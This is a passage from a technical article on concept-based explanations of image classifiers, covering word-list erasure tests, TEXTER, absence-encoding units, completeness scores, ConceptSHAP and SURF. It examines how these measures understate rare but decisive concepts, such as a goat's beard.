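| tail, pet | tail | tail |
| pet | pet | pet |
| sofa, collar | sofa; collar | sofa and collar together |
| sofa | none | none |

Erasing "sofa" alone leaves a tail strength of 0.64, and the classifier still answers "cat", but erasing both "sofa" and "collar" leaves 0.28, and it no longer does. A reader of the third row would conclude that the classifier accepts either a sofa or a collar as evidence. In the last row, erasing the entire list doesn't change the answer, so the analysis would exclude the photograph.

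Real lists contain many substitutes. For deer, one frequent word in the paper is "rack", which hunters use for antlers. Another explanation combined "rack" with a negative strength for "industrial", and Canizales and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifier separates the two meanings of the word. But "rack" may appear simply because "antlers" was too rare in captions to make the list, which would leave "rack" as one of the nearest words.

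### "Milk" for a cat

The researchers tested CLIP itself, ResNet18 and VGG19 on RIVAL10, ten classes of animals and objects from ImageNet, and EuroSAT, satellite images of ten kinds of land. Image coverage is the share of the analysed images to which an explanation applies. These are the leading explanations for images that the classifiers got right. A minus sign marks a negative strength, and all the sets in the middle column come from Ortho:

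| Classifier and class | Sufficient to keep the prediction | Erasure changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, frog | reptile (94%) | reptile (99%, SpLiCE) |
| CLIP, deer | hunting (74%) | hunting (58%, LEACE) |
| ResNet18, car | flight − (88%) | wheel with barrier − (89%, LEACE) |
| ResNet18, annual crop | plate (99%) | brown (100%, Ortho) |
| VGG19, cat | milk (57%) | agricultural − (35%, LEACE) |
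| VGG19, annual crop | modest (96%) | beach (92%, LEACE) |

The two figures for cats come from different tests. Keeping "milk" and erasing the other 199 words preserved the answer "cat" in 57 percent of the images, while erasing "agricultural" with LEACE changed the answer in 35 percent. Since the strength of "agricultural" was negative, erasing it made the images more agricultural. Erasing only "milk" with Ortho changed the answer in just 16 percent, so the answer seldom depended on "milk", although that word alone was often enough to preserve it.

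None of the leading words for cats names a part of a cat, and they include "owl", "smoke", "steak" and "moon". The list may be part of the reason. Cats and milk often appear together in stories and captions, so the two words probably have fairly similar vectors, and "milk" could stand in for "whiskers" or "paw" as "pet" stood in for "tail". It may also be easy for a word to be sufficient, because the 312 or more dimensions outside the list stay in place throughout, and a small contribution from almost any cat-like word might restore the answer. For VGG19's annual crops, "modest", "memorial", "jacket" and "ghost" were each sufficient on their own in at least 86 percent of the images, and a satellite image of a field is unlikely to contain evidence of all four.

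The map is another possible cause, given how badly VGG19 did in the round trip. The researchers had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge which words were relevant to each class. By this measure, CLIP's explanations were the most plausible and VGG19's the least, and the researchers suggest that the linear map may be responsible for the difference. But VGG19 may also be using stranger evidence, such as the creamy white of some cats' fur. The published tables include correctly classified cats only for VGG19, so we can't tell from them whether "milk" would disappear with a network that is easier to map.

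The other checks do not settle this either. The researchers split the images of each class in two and found that the most frequent explanations were mostly the same in both halves. This rules out explanations that arise from a few unusual photographs, but a faulty map would produce the same odd word in both halves. A better control would be to replace "milk" with random directions, as TCAV does, and count how often one of those is sufficient. Adding "whiskers", "paw" and "tail" to the list by hand would also help, and is easy because the method accepts any list.

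The most direct test used an image generator to edit the concepts out of the pictures, for example by replacing the sea and the freight in photographs of ships with white. The classifiers kept their original answer for 96 percent of the edited images, although erasing the same words internally had changed it. The words also still had positive strengths after the edit. The researchers conclude that classifiers infer concepts from context, which agrees with the bird-tail test. The result is also consistent with the vector for "sea" responding largely to ships. In either case, "sea" in an explanation does not show that the classifier used the water in the image.

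A few short explanations usually cover all the analysed images, and the paper recommends that people concentrate on these and treat the many others as niche cases. This also puts rare concepts at a disadvantage. Even if "beard" made the list and were decisive for every bearded goat, it would apply to only a fifth of the goats and would probably be among the niche cases.

### Asking what the classifier used

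A word can also get into an explanation just because its object is large. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) includes an example of a cat photographed among cushions. Text-To-Concept, an earlier method that compares the whole image with a list of phrases, explained the prediction "cat" with "cushions". The paper's own method, TEXTER, returned "whisker spots".

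TEXTER finds the six internal units that contributed most to the prediction. It then generates a picture that strongly activates those units, maps the picture into CLIP's space and returns the three phrases that match it best. A feature's size in the photograph therefore matters less, as long as the feature strongly affects the score.

The phrases come from a "concept bank" built for each image. One language model supplies 100 descriptions of the class, and a second model, which takes the photograph as input, adds 30 more. These 30 could include a goat's beard whenever one is visible, even if beards are rare among goats. This is a clear improvement on a fixed list, though it depends on the model detecting the beard.

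Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that TEXTER still cannot retrieve a concept that is missing from the bank or poorly represented in it, so the explanation may be incomplete or biased. The method returns its three best matches even when all 130 phrases match badly. The researchers suggest treating uniformly low similarities or an unstable ranking as a sign that the bank needs more phrases. It would be useful to print this warning next to every explanation.

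Yamauchi and colleagues offer modest evidence that the phrases are faithful. For each phrase, they used a segmentation program to score the regions of the image, then deleted the best-matching regions first. For ResNet-50, the average class score during deletion (lower is better) was 0.280 with TEXTER's phrases, 0.300 with phrases drawn at random from the same bank, and 0.308 with Text-To-Concept. They note that such a test can fail for fine details, and for phrases like "cat body" and "striped pattern" that cover much the same region. The explanations are therefore still checked with masks, which have the same difficulty with small parts as before.

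### Concepts that matter because they are absent

All the masking methods in the earlier sections start from something visible in the photograph. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show that this leaves out a whole class of evidence. A unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's value:

$$f_j(x \text{ with the concept}) < f_j(x \text{ without it})$$

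To respond to the absence of a concept, a unit needs only a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept, and some other input that keeps its value up when the concept is missing. A unit for Irish setters might respond to a setter's snout and also be suppressed by the snouts of similar breeds, such as spaniels. A photograph of a setter contains no spaniel snout to cover, so masking parts of it cannot reveal the suppression.

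To find out whether ordinary networks do this, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated each unit in a late layer most strongly and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into one corner. The patch was either random or one that had produced a very low value in the same unit:

| Average value | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Patch that had produced a low value | 0.94 | 0.03 |

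The random patches rule out the possibility that any pasted square would have had the same effect. The test does not name what suppressed the unit, so a person has to decide by looking at the patches. In the examples shown, the suppressing patches often came from closely related classes. For example, one unit responded to Border Collies and was suppressed by Leonbergers, another dog breed.

The absence of a feature can also decide a medical prediction. In one experiment, every benign skin lesion in the training images had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. A standard correction taught the network not to use the patch as evidence for "benign". When the researchers put patches beside the malignant lesions, the network recognised only 17 percent of them, because it still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Correcting for that as well raised the figure to 43 percent.

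Word lists have an advantage here because they can include a concept that appears in none of a class's images. The strongest single word for ResNet18's cars was "flight", with a negative strength, and RIVAL10 has a class for planes. Perhaps the network recognises a car partly by the absence of anything that flies. The erasure experiment cannot confirm this, since it only raises "flight" from below average to zero. A proper test would be to add the concept to the image and check whether the car score falls.

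Hesse and colleagues recommend running the classifier on images of other classes and looking for regions that lower the score of the class being explained. For the goat classifier, this would mean computing the goat score for photographs of sheep. If the wool lowered that score, wool would belong in the explanation of the goat class, even though searching only goat photographs would never have revealed it.

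## Completeness scores and what they miss about rare concepts

A completeness score measures how well the concepts alone can recover a classifier's answers. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced the score. It can reveal a gap in the concept set before anyone has thought of the missing concept, such as wool or beards. But because the score averages over images, it hardly changes when a rare concept is missing.

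### From concept scores back to a class

The method splits the classifier *f* at a chosen layer. The first part turns an image *x* into the layer's values, and the second part, *h*, turns those values into a probability for each class. Each of the *m* concepts has a unit-length concept vector. At every position on the grid, the method takes the dot product of the layer's values with each concept vector and sets low products to zero, since these indicate only that the concept is absent. It then rescales the results to get the concept scores $v_c(x)$.

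A recovery function *g* then tries to rebuild the layer's values from the concept scores alone, and *h* classifies the result. If *y* is the correct class, completeness is

$$\eta=\frac{\sup_g \Pr\big[\,y=\arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\,\big]-a_r}{\Pr\big[\,y=\arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\,\big]-a_r}$$

The first term in the numerator is the accuracy with the best possible *g*, written "sup", and the first term in the denominator is the classifier's own accuracy. Both are measured on images kept out of training. Subtracting the accuracy of random guessing, $a_r$, from each gives useless concepts a score of 0 and concepts that preserve the full accuracy a score of 1. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small neural network with 500 hidden units as *g*.

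Leaving out a single concept can lower the completeness score from 1 to 0. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when an odd number of features is present, and each feature appears independently in half of the images. If one feature is left out, the others don't help predict the output at all.

### Tests with shapes and animals

Yeh and colleagues also search for new concepts by choosing the vectors that give the highest completeness. They tested the search on synthetic images with up to 15 shapes in random colours and places. A network had to answer 15 yes-or-no questions about each image, and the answers depended on only five of the shapes. One question was whether exactly one of two particular shapes was present.

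Twenty graduate students then looked at example patches for the five concepts that each method had found, and picked the shape the patches had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes with the new search, compared with an average of 3.9 for principal component analysis, 3.8 for K-means and 3.0 for ACE run on patches. This is good evidence that completeness helps to find the concepts a network needs, but the test contained no rare concepts, since every shape appeared in half of the images.

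A more realistic test used photographs of 50 kinds of animal and an Inception-V3 model with an accuracy of 0.9. The search produced 70 concepts and reached higher completeness than the other methods. Removing near-duplicates left 53 concepts. The concepts included grass, wolf-like faces and the ears of several animals.

A second part of the search makes rare concepts harder to find. It rewards each concept vector for resembling its *K* nearest patches in the training images, where *K* is half the average class size. With 26,905 training photographs in 50 classes, *K* is about 269. If a beard were visible in 50 photographs, each would have to supply more than five beard patches on average to fill the list. Otherwise the remaining patches would show something else, perhaps throats, and the search would favour a vector that fits those too. A smaller *K* would help, and Yeh and colleagues say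 that users normally choose it according to how frequent they want the concepts to be.

### A missing beard

Suppose that a classifier has ten equally common classes, an accuracy of 0.90 and a chance accuracy of 0.10. The test set has 1,000 images, 100 of them of goats, and 20 of the goats have a visible beard. The concept set contains everything the classifier uses except the beard. In 12 of the 20 bearded images the beard is decisive, so that the classifier is right but the recovered answer is wrong. For simplicity, let the classifier's accuracy be 0.90 in every group:

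| Test images | Number | Classifier correct | Correct from the concepts alone | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 888 | 0.985 |
| Goats | 100 | 90 | 78 | 0.85 |
| Bearded goats | 20 | 18 | 6 | 0.25 |
| All except bearded goats | 980 | 882 | 882 | 1.00 |

Completeness is (0.888 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 0.985, for the whole test set, but (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 0.25, for the bearded goats. The concepts fail to explain two-thirds of the classifier's correct answers on bearded goats, yet the overall score is above 0.95, which Yeh and colleagues treat as the usual target when they describe how to tune their search. A set could lack three concepts like the beard, each decisive in a different 12 images, and still score 0.955.

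In general, if a missing concept costs the recovery function a share *d* of its correct answers in a group that makes up a share *q* of the images, completeness falls by

$$\frac{q\,d}{A-a_r}$$

where *A* is the classifier's accuracy. Here *d* is 0.60, as a share of all bearded images, and *q* is 0.02, so the fall is 0.015. Even if the beard had been decisive in every bearded image that the classifier got right, the fall would have been only 0.0225.

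The original paper already defines completeness for a single class, which would give 0.85 for the goats. The same calculation works for any other group of images, provided that *g* is trained on all the images and then kept fixed. A new *g* trained on bearded goats alone could output "goat" every time and would appear complete without using any concepts.

Twenty images are too few to learn a reliable concept vector, but they are enough to detect a gap this large. The estimate of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.13, so the true value is very unlikely to be near 1. The calculation needs only a yes-or-no label for each image, not an outline of the beard.

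### ConceptSHAP

A user may also want to know how much each concept contributes to completeness. Adding the concepts one at a time gives different answers in different orders, because a concept adds little once a similar one is in the set. ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues adapted from a rule for dividing winnings in cooperative games, averages over every order. If *C* is the full set, the share of concept *i* is

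$$s_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{c_i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{c_i\})-\eta(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the rise in completeness when concept *i* joins the set *S*, and the fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the concepts in *S* come before *i*. This is the only rule that meets four conditions: the concepts' shares add up to the total completeness, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, a concept that never changes completeness gets zero, and if a completeness score is a weighted sum of two others, each concept's share is the same weighted sum of its shares under those two. With 53 concepts there are about nine quadrillion sets to evaluate, so the researchers estimated the shares by regression.

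ConceptSHAP inherits the bias against rare concepts. Take a concept that is simply present or absent, and present in a share *q* of the images. Whatever else is in the set, learning about this concept can raise the best possible accuracy by at most *q*. It can correct the answers on the images that show it, and it helps elsewhere only because the best guess no longer has to suit those images as well. Therefore

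$$s_i\le\frac{q}{A-a_r}$$

The beard's share cannot exceed 0.02/0.80, or 0.025, however much the classifier relies on it. Suppose the beard contributes this maximum when it is added first and 0.015 when it is added last. If the other concepts are always added as one block, the beard's share is the average, 0.02, and theirs is 0.98. A share of 0.02 is close to the highest the beard could have, but a reader who didn't know that it appears in only 2 percent of the images would naturally take it to be trivial.

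### Random concepts that look complete

Completeness can also be too high for a set of concepts that explain nothing. A late layer separates the classes well, and even directions chosen at random preserve much of that separation. A flexible recovery function can then predict the class from meaningless scores. In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the scores for a random direction still contain predictive information.

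Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, compared CLIP's vector for each image from ten everyday classes with 60 phrases chosen at random from a dictionary. A linear classifier given only the 60 similarities classified 89.2 percent of the images correctly. Accuracy was 90.9 percent with 60 relevant concepts suggested by a language model instead, and 94.6 percent with all 512 of CLIP's values. If the last figure counts as the original classifier's accuracy, the random phrases have a completeness of 0.94 and the relevant concepts 0.96.

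The difference was much larger for 200 species of birds, where 400 random phrases gave an accuracy of 52.2 percent (a completeness of 0.73) and 400 relevant ones gave 65.1 percent (0.91). Random phrases are apparently less of a problem when the classes are hard to tell apart. The network was a transformer, so the figures may differ for convolutional networks. Wang and Paschke recommend reporting the relative gain in accuracy over random concepts, which was 1.9 percent for the everyday classes and 24.7 percent for the birds.

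Adding 60 arbitrary words to a set without "beard" might well also let *g* recognise the bearded goats, and even the subgroup score would then be high. A low subgroup score is therefore better evidence than a high one. Interpreting a high score would require comparing it with the score of random concepts on the same images.

Concepts with sensible names can also contain hidden information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test for this. The test selects the concepts whose true labels are least related to the class, then trains one simple classifier on those labels and another on a model's predictions of the same concepts. If the predictions identify the class much better than the true labels do, they must contain something besides the named concepts. For example, if a model's "grass" scores identified goats much better than the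 true grass labels did, the scores might be responding to beards.

### SURF, a surrogate without training

Kumar and Ahuja proposed their weighted-sum test, called SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), because they considered recovery functions like *g* too complicated. They argue that a reader who sees a list of concepts with importances will try to combine them in a simple way, and that a test should do the same. For each class *i*, SURF computes

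$$\hat y_i=b_i+\sum_{k}\alpha_{i,k}\,p_{i,k}$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the amount of concept *k* in the image, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for the class, and $b_i$ is the classifier's own constant for that class. Nothing in the formula needs training. One error measure is the average difference between these class scores and the classifier's. The other converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the differences, so that 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap.

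They then checked whether each test could recognise a bad explanation. For a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes, they built a perfect explanation from the classifier's own weights. They replaced first its importances and then its concept vectors too with random numbers. They compared SURF with completeness and with a measure from ICE, a method that finds concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation, as CRAFT does. The table shows how often the recovered top class matched the classifier's:

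| Test | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, trained as in the original paper | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's measure | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

Random concepts scored far higher than the perfect explanation on the completeness test. The perfect explanation's score of 9.0 percent is probably due to poor training, because its concept scores contain all the information needed to calculate the class scores. Completeness is defined by the best possible *g*, but an actual test has to use the *g* found in training. A score can therefore be low because *g* was poorly trained or high because *g* is flexible.

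ICE's measure detected the random concepts but not the random importances, because it ignores importances. With random importances, SURF still found the right top class for 97.5 percent of the images, but its probability error rose from 0 to 0.862. This is a good reason to compare all the class probabilities and not only the top class.

Kumar and Ahuja went on to test seven methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class:

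| Method | Error in probabilities | Error in class scores | Top class recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

CDISCO finds concepts by singular value decomposition. The sparse autoencoder also came first on the convolutional networks VGG11 and InceptionV3, although its probability error on VGG11 was 0.567. MCD did better than the sparse autoencoder on a network that predicts facial attributes. The researchers suspect that many methods do badly because they learn each class's concepts only from images of that class, and so describe images of other classes poorly.

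The ranking partly reflects how each method defines importance. A ConceptSHAP value is a share of completeness and was not intended as a weight in a sum of class scores. Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances for MCD and HU-MCD directly from the classifier's weights, which suits a weighted sum. They also set both methods' uninterpretable remainder to zero, so neither gained from information that a reader would not see. They would presumably defend using ConceptSHAP values as weights by saying that readers treat importances that way anyway.

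SURF fixes the problem of random concepts but not that of rare ones. If a missing beard is decisive in 1.2 percent of the images, those images can add at most 0.012 to the average probability error, which is small even compared with the best method's 0.195. Kumar and Ahuja balanced their test images by class so that common classes would not dominate the result. One could balance the images by concept for the same reason.

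### The weight of a common concept

A theorem shows how frequency enters the completeness score. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) starts from three axioms for measuring the influence of one concept. First, the influence must be a sum over examples. Second, splitting an example into two identical ones that share its probability must not change the total. Third, an example must count for more when the concept and the prediction agree. Together, the first two axioms mean that each kind of example counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

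Let *h(x)* be +1 if the classifier answers "goat" and −1 otherwise, and let *c(x)* be +1 if the concept is present and −1 otherwise. Feng and colleagues judge the recovered answer against the classifier's prediction instead of the correct class, which makes sense when the aim is to explain the classifier, mistakes included. They prove that the best accuracy obtainable from a single concept is

$$\frac12+\frac12\sum_{\ell=\pm1}\big|\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)\mid c(x)=\ell]\,\big|\cdot\Pr(c(x)=\ell)$$

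The expectation for $\ell=1$ is the average prediction on images that show the concept. This average is called the concept-conditioned measure and is used for sufficiency. The formula multiplies it by the share of images that show the concept, so a rare concept has little effect on the result even when its concept-conditioned measure is perfect.

In the 1,000 test images, suppose that a classifier answers "goat" for exactly the 100 goats. Horns are visible on 80 goats and 20 other animals:

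| Concept | Images that show it | Concept-conditioned measure | Best accuracy from this concept alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.90 |
| Beard | 20 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Horns | 100 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

The answer is "goat" for every image with a beard, but for only 80 percent of images with horns. Horns still add three times as much accuracy because they are five times as common. Reporting the concept-conditioned measure alongside the number of images containing the concept would show reliability and frequency separately.

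A third quantity, the average of *c(x)* over images classified as goats, is meant to measure whether the concept is necessary. For the beard it is −0.6, because 80 of the 100 goats show no beard. Feng and colleagues prove that a continuous version of TCAV comes close to this quantity, but only if the network represents all images of the class in almost the same way. That would have to include both bearded and beardless goats, so the result is of limited use here.

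All these measures are correlations, so if every bearded goat also has horns, the beard gets the maximum of 1.0 even if the classifier uses only the horns.

### Figures that would reveal the gap

Completeness could be reported by subgroup, following research on fairness. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports that simple explanations of models for tabular data matched the models' predictions up to 21 percent less well for disadvantaged groups than on average. One of its measures, as *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) defines it, is the largest gap between any group and the average. In the goat example, that gap in completeness would be 0.985 − 0.25, or 0.735.

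Subgroup scores require someone to choose which groups to label. If nobody has thought to label beards, it would be useful to start by listing the images on which the recovered answer differs from the classifier's, similar to the photographs with the largest remainder in HU-MCD. In the example, this list contains 12 images, all of bearded goats. With real data, it would also include images on which the answers differ because of errors in *g*.

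An explanation should also include the number of images that show each concept, in both the data used to build the explanation and the data used to test it. Readers could then judge a small ConceptSHAP value against its upper limit.

Finally, researchers should report which concepts they tried and dropped, and why. In their figures for the animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues showed only concepts whose nearest patches in the class had an average similarity above 0.8. That makes the figures easier to understand, but it could hide an important concept with few good examples. People prefer short lists, so the dropped concepts could go in a separate table. A row for the goats might be: "Beard: visible in 20 of 100 test images; dropped because the concept vector was unreliable; completeness on these images 0.25."
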